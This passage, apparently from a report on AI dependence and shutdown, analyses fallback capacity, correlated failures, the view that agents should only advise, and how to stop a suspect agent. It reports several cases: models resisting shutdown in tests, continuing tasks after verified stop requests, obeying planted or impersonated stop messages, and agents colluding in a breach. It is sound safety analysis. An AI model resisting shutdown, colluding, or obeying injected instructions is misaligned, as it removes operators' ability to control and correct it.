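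The episode was a mild test of dependence. The research firm Gartner points out that the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. If they had spent three years building services around the model, those earlier arrangements might no longer have existed. *The Once and Future Fable 2* concludes that people need to work out how to take down a model before they have to, or they may do it haphazardly and destructively.

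The withdrawal is also relevant to Scher's question about shared flaws. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic presented this as evidence that the finding was not dangerous. The company had an interest in that conclusion, although Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. If the behaviour had been dangerous, however, moving customers to Opus 4.8 or a rival model would not have removed the danger.

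The same policy could have applied to another developer's model. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government, and Perez notes that OpenAI delayed its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request during the same period. A company that had planned to replace Fable 5 with another developer's strongest model might therefore have found that model held back too. A weaker substitute was less likely to be held back.

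### When every customer moves at once

A customer's rehearsed switch to another model can work perfectly because no one else is switching at the time, but when a model is withdrawn, all its customers have to switch at once.

In a hypothetical market, agents do 100 units of work an hour, 30 of them on one model. The other models handle the remaining 70 units at 80 per cent of their capacity, which leaves them 17.5 units to spare. If the one model becomes unavailable, the others cannot handle 12.5 of its 30 units, more than 40 per cent of the displaced work. Agents may also retry failed requests, which adds to the load on the remaining models.

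Waymo's remote staff had a similar problem during the San Francisco blackout, when many cars relied on the same group of people. Human fallbacks for AI agents could fail in the same way if several companies use one agency for temporary workers.

Fable 5 already had a fallback in daily use. It could send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* gives Anthropic's figure that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Although regular use is a good way to check that a fallback works, it doesn't show that the fallback could handle every session, which would mean at least 20 times as many sessions as Opus 4.8 usually receives from Fable 5.

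There seem to be no published figures on how much work moved to each substitute in June, or on whether the substitutes slowed down. The strain on the substitutes probably depends on why the model is unavailable. If a government orders its withdrawal, the developer can load an older model onto the same processors. After a fire or a long power cut at the developer's data centres, those processors are unavailable too, and customers have to compete for computing capacity elsewhere.

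Providers could reduce the problem by reserving capacity for services that can tolerate only short outages and making other customers wait. In the example above, the 17.5 spare units would be more than enough if only 10 of the 30 displaced units were urgent. The priorities would have to be agreed beforehand, since every customer has a reason to call its own work urgent. Customers could also choose different fallbacks, so they don't all switch to the same one. Where the danger allows it, the developer could move customers in groups, but an order that takes effect immediately leaves little time for that.

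### Do the backups fail independently?

Capacity aside, a backup is useful only if it still works when the main system has failed. Imagine that an ambulance-dispatching agent has a 0.001 probability of failing in any given hour, or about one failure every six weeks. The service adds a second channel with the same probability of failure. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

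0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. That is about once in 114 years.

If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. The remaining failures are independent and add only 0.0009 × 0.0009, or about 0.0000008. The total is about one in ten thousand, so the service loses both channels about once every 14 months.

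A third channel with the same shared cause would make almost no difference, because it would reduce only the chance of independent failures, which is already the smaller term. Cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would make failure of both channels about nine times rarer. Designers of a service with two channels should therefore usually look for shared causes before adding more channels.

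Bloomfield and Rushby call it "simplistic" to multiply failure probabilities in this way. They accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but say there is no feasible way to validate that the components' failures are independent. Engineers can establish modest confidence in independence, or find signs that it is absent. Some situations are hard, and every component may misread them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the pedestrian thrown under the wheels of the Cruise taxi, and doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

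John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing an acceptance test, the programs ran on one million randomly generated inputs.

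Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. The programmers had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were difficult for many of them, so they made mistakes that affected the same inputs.

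Diversity still helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average. From the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37, which is 19 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. Advocates of the method objected that the students' development process had not been rigorous enough, so the exact numbers may not carry over to professional teams. They certainly don't carry over directly to AI models, but the experiment shows that programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs.

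Language models may have more in common than those programs did. Their developers use similar architectures and train them on overlapping text from the internet, and some models learn from the outputs of others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree about 33 per cent of the time.

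Models that shared a developer or an architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reported a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models acting as judges tended to favour models that made mistakes similar to their own.

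The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It can't be used as the shared fraction in the dispatching calculation, because it doesn't measure how often one model fails when the other does. It is more relevant to a monitor that compares two models and raises an alarm when they disagree, since that monitor misses the error when both choose the same wrong answer. The figure also comes from multiple-choice questions, whereas a dispatching service may fail because of a lost connection or an expired password, so an operator needs to measure shared failures on its own work.

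In his study of AI incidents, Perez checked 24 cases in which his two coding models, from different developers, agreed, and he overruled their shared answer in five. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, and some of the five may have been matters of judgement. But a system that accepted every answer the models agreed on would have accepted all five.

Because independence is so hard to establish, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using diversity for the more modest purpose of reducing how often the last safeguard is needed. A nuclear plant typically has an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant running within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a much higher standard. The safety case relies on the shutdown system, but the limitation system almost certainly makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which is valuable because they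 are disruptive and expensive.

The dispatching service could use the same arrangement. Its main agent fails about once in 1,000 hours, and a weaker model from another developer takes over. If the weaker model handles nine out of ten of these failures, the service needs its simple nearest-ambulance program only about once in 10,000 hours. The program's service can be cruder because it runs so rarely. Failures shared by the two models still matter, but the final protection does not depend on there being none. The program needs separate access to the calls and ambulance positions, or a loss of data will disable all three systems.

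### Components that may deceive

The calculations so far treat a failed component as one that is absent or wrong. A component that sends conflicting information to different parts of the system is harder to tolerate. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In the paper, generals must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. In a machine, a loose connection can have the same effect as a traitor, since two units may read the same weak signal differently.

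The number of components needed to tolerate *f* faulty ones depends on how they can fail:

| How a faulty component behaves | Components needed | To tolerate one | To tolerate two |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes silent, and the others can detect this | *f* + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It gives a wrong answer to a trustworthy voter | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| It may tell different components different things, and they have no trustworthy voter or unforgeable messages | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 |

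If a component fails by going silent, one working partner is enough. If it can fail by giving wrong answers, a third component is needed so that the two correct answers form a majority, as with the three autopilots in automatic landing. The reason for requiring a fourth is less obvious.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, control a valve and must agree whether to open it. A's job is to announce a decision, and the others will follow it.

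1. A is faulty. It tells B to open the valve and tells C to keep it shut.
2. B and C compare messages. B truthfully reports that A said "open".
3. C now has "shut" from A and a report of "open" from B. Either A has sent conflicting messages or B is lying about what A said, and C sees exactly the same evidence in both cases.

No rule for C works in every such case. If C always follows A, a faulty A can split the group. If C gives equal weight to B's report, a faulty B can make C disregard a working A.

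A fourth agent, D, solves the problem when only one of the four is faulty. B, C and D each receive A's message and pass it on to the other two, so each has three reports. If A told two of them "open" and one "shut", all three see the same majority and open the valve. If A is honest and B lies, C and D each still have two truthful reports against one false one.

Digital signatures reduce the number of agents needed for agreement. If A signs its messages, B can't forge one, and if A sends two different instructions, C can prove it. Signatures do not make the content correct, though. If the agents are voting on whether it is safe to open the valve, honest agents with the right answer still have to outnumber the faulty ones.

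All these formulas assume a limit on how many components are faulty. Copies of a single model may break that assumption, because a circumstance that leads one copy to deceive may lead the others to do the same. Perez recounts that in the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack. A system of 1,200 replicas that had to reach agreement without signatures or a trustworthy voter could tolerate at most 399 faulty ones, though the agents in the breach were not replicas in a voting system.

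For an ambulance service, adding more copies of the same agent would therefore be a poor defence against deception. A simple program that sends the nearest ambulance is a better last resort.

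## The view that agents should not hold roles that cannot stop

An ambulance service that keeps a simple nearest-ambulance program as its last resort could let that program dispatch ambulances every day and use the agent only to improve on its choices. The program would choose an ambulance for each call, and the agent would have five seconds to suggest a better one, perhaps because an accident was about to block a bridge. If no suggestion came, the program's choice would stand. The program could also reject any suggestion that, by its own estimate, would add more than two minutes to the journey. If the agent were switched off, some ambulances would arrive later, but every caller would still get one.

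On this view, a simpler system or a person should hold any role that cannot stop, and an agent should only advise or optimise. The agent can then stop at any time, so fail-safe design is enough for it.

### Why not verify a fallback instead?

A function that cannot stop needs a fallback that is known to work, and engineers can test a fallback only if they know what it has to do. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the hazards of an AI system built for a specific function can be predicted from that function and its setting. For a general-purpose model, the analyst would have to consider everything people might ask it to do and everywhere they might use it. An agent that dispatches ambulances may also start scheduling their repairs and reordering drugs, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. Engineers cannot verify that a fallback covers all of an agent's duties if they cannot list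 them.

Limiting the agent to advice on one function shortens the list again and removes the handover. A fallback that starts when the agent fails depends on someone noticing the failure in time, whereas the nearest-ambulance program is already running, and staff can see every day whether it works. Bad advice is still a hazard, but the program's two-minute limit bounds the harm from any one suggestion.

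The arrangement works only if a simpler system can do the job at least tolerably. No simple program can talk to a frightened caller and work out what is wrong, for example. People have to hold such roles, and the view then depends on people staying able to do the work.

### Limiting the trust placed in AI

Bloomfield and Rushby come close to this view, although they write about the components of a system rather than the jobs an agent should have. They contrast two approaches to assurance. In the "trustworthiness" approach, developers try to make the AI itself reliable through careful training and internal guardrails. In the "dependability" approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, developers rely on the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, as in runtime assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby expect most real designs to fall between the two.

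The most important factor in their scheme is whether the guard itself needs AI. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can have a guard that uses no AI. Conventional navigation equipment measures the aircraft's position, and conventional guidance turns it back at the boundary, whatever the AI commands. A self-driving car's guard has a harder task because it has to recognise other road users.

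In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same interpretation of the road could have made the same mistake.

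Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers may be able to change the job when a guard would need AI. A shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. Similarly, a company could let an agent propose payments only to suppliers on an approved list, so that a conventional program could check each one.

The drawback of simple guards is that their interventions are crude. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They propose adding a second AI system, dedicated to safety, that changes lanes earlier so that emergency braking is needed less often, much as a nuclear plant's limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns. They also propose several simple guards, each for a narrow setting such as dense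 traffic or an open motorway, with a verified detector to choose between them.

*AI Guardrails* (University of York, 2024) questions whether the popular idea of a guardrail is too simple. It looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, particularly from general-purpose AI. Chemical plants show how specific such controls can be.

### Layers of protection in a chemical plant

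A reaction vessel that must not overheat might have four layers of protection:

1. **Process control.** A computer adjusts valves and pumps to hold the vessel near its target of 80°C.
2. **Alarm and operator.** At 90°C an alarm sounds, and a person finds the cause or reduces the feed.
3. **Safety instrumented system.** At 100°C, separate sensors and logic close the feed valve, whatever the control computer commands.
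4. **Emergency shutdown.** If detectors find fire or leaking gas, or someone presses the button, valves isolate the whole unit. Engineers often build this layer as part of the third.

How much the layers help depends on how independently they fail. Suppose process control lets the vessel overheat once in 10 years, operators miss one alarm in 10, and the safety system fails once in 1,000 demands. If these failures are independent, the vessel overheats unchecked about once in 100,000 years.

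Most documented uses of AI in such plants are above the first layer, where the AI recommends operating targets, predicts equipment failures, sorts alarms or drafts work instructions. In a few cases, AI controls the process directly. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning system control part of a chemical plant for 35 days, and ENEOS Materials later adopted the approach. The safety system and emergency shutdown remained separate from the AI.

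This separation does not protect the second layer if the AI also sorts alarms. Bad data might lead it to recommend too high a temperature and also to hide the resulting alarm. If every overheating happened this way, the operators would no longer help, and the vessel in the example would overheat unchecked once in 10,000 years instead of once in 100,000. A plant can avoid this by sending critical alarms directly to the operators.

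The safety layers can stop the plant without the AI, provided nobody has tampered with them, but they cannot keep it producing. If the plant makes chlorine for a city's drinking water, shutting it down may be safe for its workers but eventually dangerous for the city. Someone therefore has to be able to run the plant without the AI.

### Proving that people can run the plant

One proposal would require operators to demonstrate that they can operate without AI, instead of just claiming it in a manual. The suggested standard is 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed limits for safety and quality.

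The procedure would specify the conditions for withdrawing the AI, including corrupted sensor data, settings that swing back and forth, and a process nearing the point at which the safety system would act. An operator who saw the AI's advice conflict with the instruments could also withdraw it without waiting for a specialist team. The shift supervisor would decide how long it stayed off.

A test would measure how long the crew took to bring the plant under stable manual control, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes. It would also record the crew's error rate without AI and the share of staff who had taken part in such drills. After a real failure, people would restore the AI only after finding the cause and checking its data and models. At first it would only advise, while people ran the plant and compared its recommendations with their own decisions.

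In an imagined exercise, an AI that has helped run a distillation column for three years starts to give erratic advice, and the crew switch it off. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer. The dashboard that summarised the safety margins has gone, the unsorted alarms are harder to follow, and one junior operator has never run the column without the optimiser and knows how to do so only from training slides. The scenario is not evidence about real plants, but a manager could run the exercise at a particular plant to see whether it applies there.

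The proposal does not specify how often to repeat the test or what to do if the crew fails. Staff turnover is one guide to how often. If a fifth of the operators leave each year, about 36 per cent of the crew will have joined since a test held two years ago. If the crew cannot run the plant without the AI, the AI holds a role that cannot stop, however that role is described. The consistent response would be to reduce the AI's role until the crew can pass, or to give the AI a verified fallback of its own.

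### Dependence without a decision

The main objection to the whole view is that a system can come to depend on an agent even when its design forbids it. Suppose the ambulance service needs 50 ambulances to meet its target response time with the simple program alone. With the agent's advice it needs only 44, so after a year it sells six. The agent is still only an adviser, and the program works exactly as it did when engineers verified it. But if the agent stops, the program has too few ambulances, and some patients wait too long. The agent became essential when the service sold the six ambulances, although nobody decided to give it that role.

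Factories can do the same by running closer to their limits or keeping smaller stocks. Falling attendance at OpenAI's help sessions for researchers suggests that people's habits change too. Replacing a lost skill takes an organisation longer than replacing an ambulance, and the loss may go unnoticed until someone has to work unaided.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known study of this effect looked at doctors who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those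 from the three months after.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in 648 examinations done without AI. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who thought over-reliance on AI partly explained it.

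Other explanations are possible. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Even with the AI on, the detection rate in the second period was only 25.3 per cent. Either the AI made up for only part of a loss of skill, or something else lowered both figures. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

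A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
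|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they were gaining general experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

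The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the AI is withdrawn. That would be only partly reassuring, because a fallback has to work from the first hour. A rate averaged over the whole period after withdrawal could hide a poor first week.

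Other evidence is mixed. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the team behind a long-term study in Japan, states that detection held up "without evidence of deskilling", but calls for caution and larger studies. Pedersen and colleagues note that the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI-assisted diagnosis and concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. The Polish result is therefore a reason to measure people's unassisted performance, but it is too uncertain to use as a figure in staffing plans.

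### Drills, staffing and their cost

Defenders of the view reply that organisations can maintain the skills they need. Experts cited by The Decoder recommend monitoring performance, training staff and practising regularly without AI. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the FAA urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often.

Practice alone may not be enough. In the second period of the Polish study, the doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, far more practice than any drill would provide. Their detection rate on those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent practice did not prevent it. Drills may work better if people know that someone is measuring their results and they learn what they missed, but neither colonoscopy study tested this.

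In medicine, patients may be worse off when doctors practise working without AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The share of examinations that found an adenoma rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at hospitals that introduced AI, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others. If the difference of about 5 percentage points is due to the AI, doctors practising without it would find adenomas in about five fewer patients per 100 examinations. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this, but would not test how well a doctor handles the camera.

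For a factory, the extra staff needed for manual operation are likely to cost more than the drills. Suppose an optimiser adds £2 million a year to a plant's income. Turning it off for two three-day drills a year would lose the plant about £33,000. If manual operation needs one more qualified operator on every shift, the plant has to employ about five more people to cover nights, weekends and leave. At £60,000 each, they would cost £300,000 a year.

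A staffing rule could require each shift to include enough people who have recently run the plant without AI. The ambulance service would need an equivalent rule to keep the six vehicles that now seem unnecessary. Such rules reduce the saving that made the AI attractive, and a company that follows them voluntarily has higher costs than a competitor that does not. Unless a regulator or customer insists on the reserve, managers will be under pressure to cut it after each year it goes unused.

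## Who carries out the stop when the agent is the fault

Whoever winds down an agent's work has to know what the agent was doing and what remains unfinished. The agent usually has the most information about this, so it is the obvious candidate for the job, but it may also be what has failed. Some people still favor a wind-down because an abrupt halt may leave the work in a bad state. Others prefer a plain stop because they don't want to leave a suspect agent in charge of a company's money for, say, another six minutes.

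Automated driving offers little guidance on stopping an agent that is itself at fault. At Level 4, the automated system carries out its own minimal risk manoeuvre, and the rules cover broken parts, such as a dead sensor or a failed power supply, but not a controller that works against the stop. Even the Cruise taxi that dragged a woman along the road was following a procedure meant to make the car safe.

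Perez argues that the law has made the same assumption about machines in general. Resistance to regulation has always come from people rather than their machines. Managers and engineers at Volkswagen, for example, rigged its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. A capable agent, however, may be able to work out how its operator would halt it and act to prevent that.

### Loss of service, error and misaligned aims

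How far an operator can trust an agent to wind down its own work depends on what has gone wrong. The grouping into three faults is this report's own.

In a loss of service, the agent stops responding or loses something it needs. If the model is unavailable, another program or a person has to finish the wind-down from records kept outside the agent. If only a tool is missing, there is no particular reason to doubt the agent's judgement, and it can usually carry out the rest of the wind-down. A payment agent that has lost its connection to the bank can still release its locks and list the payments it has not sent.

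In an error, the agent keeps running but gets something wrong. It may still be able to wind down unaffected work, but it cannot reliably tell how far the error extends. Something other than the agent therefore has to check each step, as was needed with the Gemini agent that lost its user's files.

Perez concludes from tests in realistic settings that agents commonly drift into harm through small steps that each seem sensible. In one study he cites, a monitor detected about 95 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step takes five seconds, that is about 18 seconds of warning. Software can block the agent's next action in that time, but a person could hardly work out what has gone wrong.

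An agent with misaligned aims may be as competent as ever while pursuing something its operator does not want. It should take no part in its own wind-down, because it can misuse any access it keeps for cleanup. Its reports may also be false, and Perez warns that such a system can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. An agent under an attacker's control needs the same treatment.

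Operators seldom know at first what kind of fault they have. A payment to an unfamiliar account could come from a misread digit, an instruction an attacker hid in an invoice, or the agent's own aims. Finding the cause may take days, but the operator has to decide right away how to stop the agent.

### A rule for choosing between a wind-down and an immediate stop

The following rule is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Let *W* be the cost of the wind-down itself and *S* the cost of an immediate stop. Let *h* be the hazard rate, which is the chance per hour that the agent causes a serious loss while it is still active, *T* the length of the wind-down in hours and *L* the size of the loss. When *h* × *T* is small, a wind-down is better if

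*W* + *h* × *T* × *L* < *S*.

Suppose an agent moves money between a company's accounts. An orderly wind-down would take six minutes and cost $5,000, while an immediate stop would leave transfers in a muddle that costs $200,000 to sort out. In the worst case, the agent could lose $50 million. The break-even hazard rate is

(200,000 − 5,000) ÷ (0.1 × 50,000,000) = 0.039 an hour,

or one serious loss in about 26 hours of winding down. Over six minutes, that is a probability of 0.39 per cent.

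If the agent has only lost a tool, its hazard rate might be one in 10,000 per hour. The expected loss during the wind-down is then $500, and winding down is clearly better than stopping immediately. If the agent has made an unexplained error, the rate might be one in ten per hour. The expected loss is then $500,000, and the operator should stop the agent immediately.

An hourly rate is misleading for an agent with misaligned aims. Cutting the wind-down from six minutes to one would reduce the risk from random errors to a sixth, but an agent that intends harm may need only a second and can choose its moment. The operator should instead consider the probability that the agent will use the wind-down to cause the loss. If it is above 0.39 per cent, an immediate stop is better, and nobody can estimate it precisely enough to be confident that it is lower.

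The operator has more control over the size of the loss. If software outside the agent first blocks all large transfers, the maximum loss might fall from $50 million to $1 million. The break-even probability then rises to 19.5 per cent. Blocking new effects therefore removes most of the disagreement between the two views, provided the agent cannot get round the block.

### Why an agent might resist a stop

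In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) examines when an agent would have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. He asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest this is hard.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 4, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent if it does nothing. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7 on average. Trying to prevent a press is worth 9.4 if it cuts the chance to 10 per cent, and trying to cause one is worth 4.6 if it raises the chance to 90 per cent. The agent will therefore try to prevent the press. If the two values were swapped, it would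 try to cause one. Thornley's proof covers a wider class of agents than those that maximise an average, but the reasoning is similar.

The second theorem suggests that an agent that can tell outcomes apart well enough to be useful will often prefer one of these two results. According to the third, a patient agent will give up something now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is a problem for work that requires patience, such as planning a power grid's maintenance over several years.

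The theorems assume, among other things, that the agent has no preference about whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that this would hold once a person had asked the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that gave weight to people's wishes might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that continuing may be harmful.

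Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe without further assumptions about how little the agent cares about human preferences. His objection is a good reason not to treat resistance as inevitable. It gives an operator less reassurance about a particular agent that has just started behaving strangely, because whether that agent cares about human preferences is then also in doubt.

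### Designs that build the stop into the agent

One response to Thornley's results is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which simulated agents collected coins on a small grid and could extend the game by reaching a button. The trained agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, without favouring longer games. Thorstad objects that this approach gives up too much when a longer run would be useful. Such an agent might not stay on long enough to finish a long repair.

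*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving the stop command lexical priority instead, meaning that the agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. If an agent adds up the value of obeying a stop and the value of its task, a valuable enough task can always outweigh obedience. For example, an agent that loses 1,000 points for disobeying will disobey for a task worth 1,500. A larger penalty only raises how much the task must be worth before the agent disobeys.

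The ranking determines whether the agent is willing to stop, but someone still has to deal with the consequences of stopping. Benavoli and colleagues consider those consequences manageable if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". Their example is an aeroplane's autopilot, which a qualified pilot can replace. For an agent with no trained substitute, meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. They leave implementing such a ranking in a real system to future work.

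Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, takes the opposite approach and makes being shut down the agent's main goal, with useful work second. The agent runs inside two nested enclosures, with an off switch between them. The inner one is weak enough that an agent that gained any dangerous ability would escape and press the switch. For example, the developers could set up a web page that shuts the agent down when it visits. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the internet would then go straight to that page.

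This is the one design of the three in which the suspect agent is supposed to carry out its own stop eagerly. Conitzer's argument that it would prevent dangerous AI requires four things:

- The developers have anticipated every dangerous ability and given each one a way to the switch.
- They test a system that can reach the switch before they build one that is dangerous.
- That system does press the switch immediately.
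- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and states them partly to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be to achieve. Perez singles out the last one because no engineer can guarantee it. After an unwanted shutdown, a company under commercial pressure might strengthen the inner enclosure and try again.

The third assumption is the immediate difficulty for an operator, because an agent with misaligned aims may not have the goal its developers tried to give it. Conitzer also worries that people might rely on such an agent for years, then lose it without warning when it finds a way to the switch. He recommends the valve as an addition to other safeguards, and it could be useful in that role, but not for a service that nobody else can provide.

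### What agents do when someone asks them to stop

In staged tests, some models have resisted shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs. Perez cautions that the situations were artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in real use. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misalignment tested.

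Thorstad adds that the most comprehensive of the earlier studies used a single task with no serious harm at stake. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting when given clearer instructions.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) is a newer study that covers more varied work. It inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and collected the next responses of seven current models. The 63,000 tests used two sets of programming and computer tasks and a set of real developers' sessions. The models could check whether a request carried the operator's digital signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases in the three settings respectively.

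In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after a signature check had confirmed to the model that the request was genuine. In most of the failures in the other two settings, the model carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

The researchers also ran tests without a signature check and planted unauthorised stop requests in files and data that the agents read. Results on Terminal-Bench 2, one of the task sets, show how the two kinds of failure compare.

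| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Obeyed an unauthorised stop, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

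When the models could not check who sent a message, those that most readily obeyed their operators also tended to obey planted messages. Fable 5 ignored almost every planted message but also 23 per cent of real requests. When it could check the sender, it complied with essentially all real requests. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is asking. The sample of planted requests is small, and the tests recorded only each model's response to a request, not what it would have done afterwards.

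An agent that obeys the wrong person can do serious damage. Perez describes how a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The agent complied. If it had been running a water company's pumps, the stranger could have messaged it to turn them off.

Some of the failures in the study resemble attempts to wind down. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a stop request was genuine but asked for a delay because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. Biyani and colleagues counted this as non-compliance, which is right for an order to stop at once. Under a category 1 stop, however, the operator might want the agent to submit the repair. A stop command should therefore specify whether the agent may finish anything, and something other than the agent should enforce the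 time limit for doing so.

### Putting the stop outside the agent

Models respond differently to the same instruction. Clearer wording removed resistance in the DeepMind follow-up. But in the original study, most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that rank above the user's. Even a 1 per cent failure rate would be too high for the last safeguard on an agent that could lose $50 million.

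A stop outside the agent does not depend on the model's output. If the operator revokes the credentials of the program that carries out the model's actions, or cuts that program's connection, the agent can no longer act through those credentials or that connection.

Carey and Everitt formalize the same idea in *Human Control* (2023), treating the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events. A person's command can shut the agent down directly, whatever it decides. But an agent may decide to obey and still leave sub-agents running, so the outside layer has to control the sub-agents' access as well.

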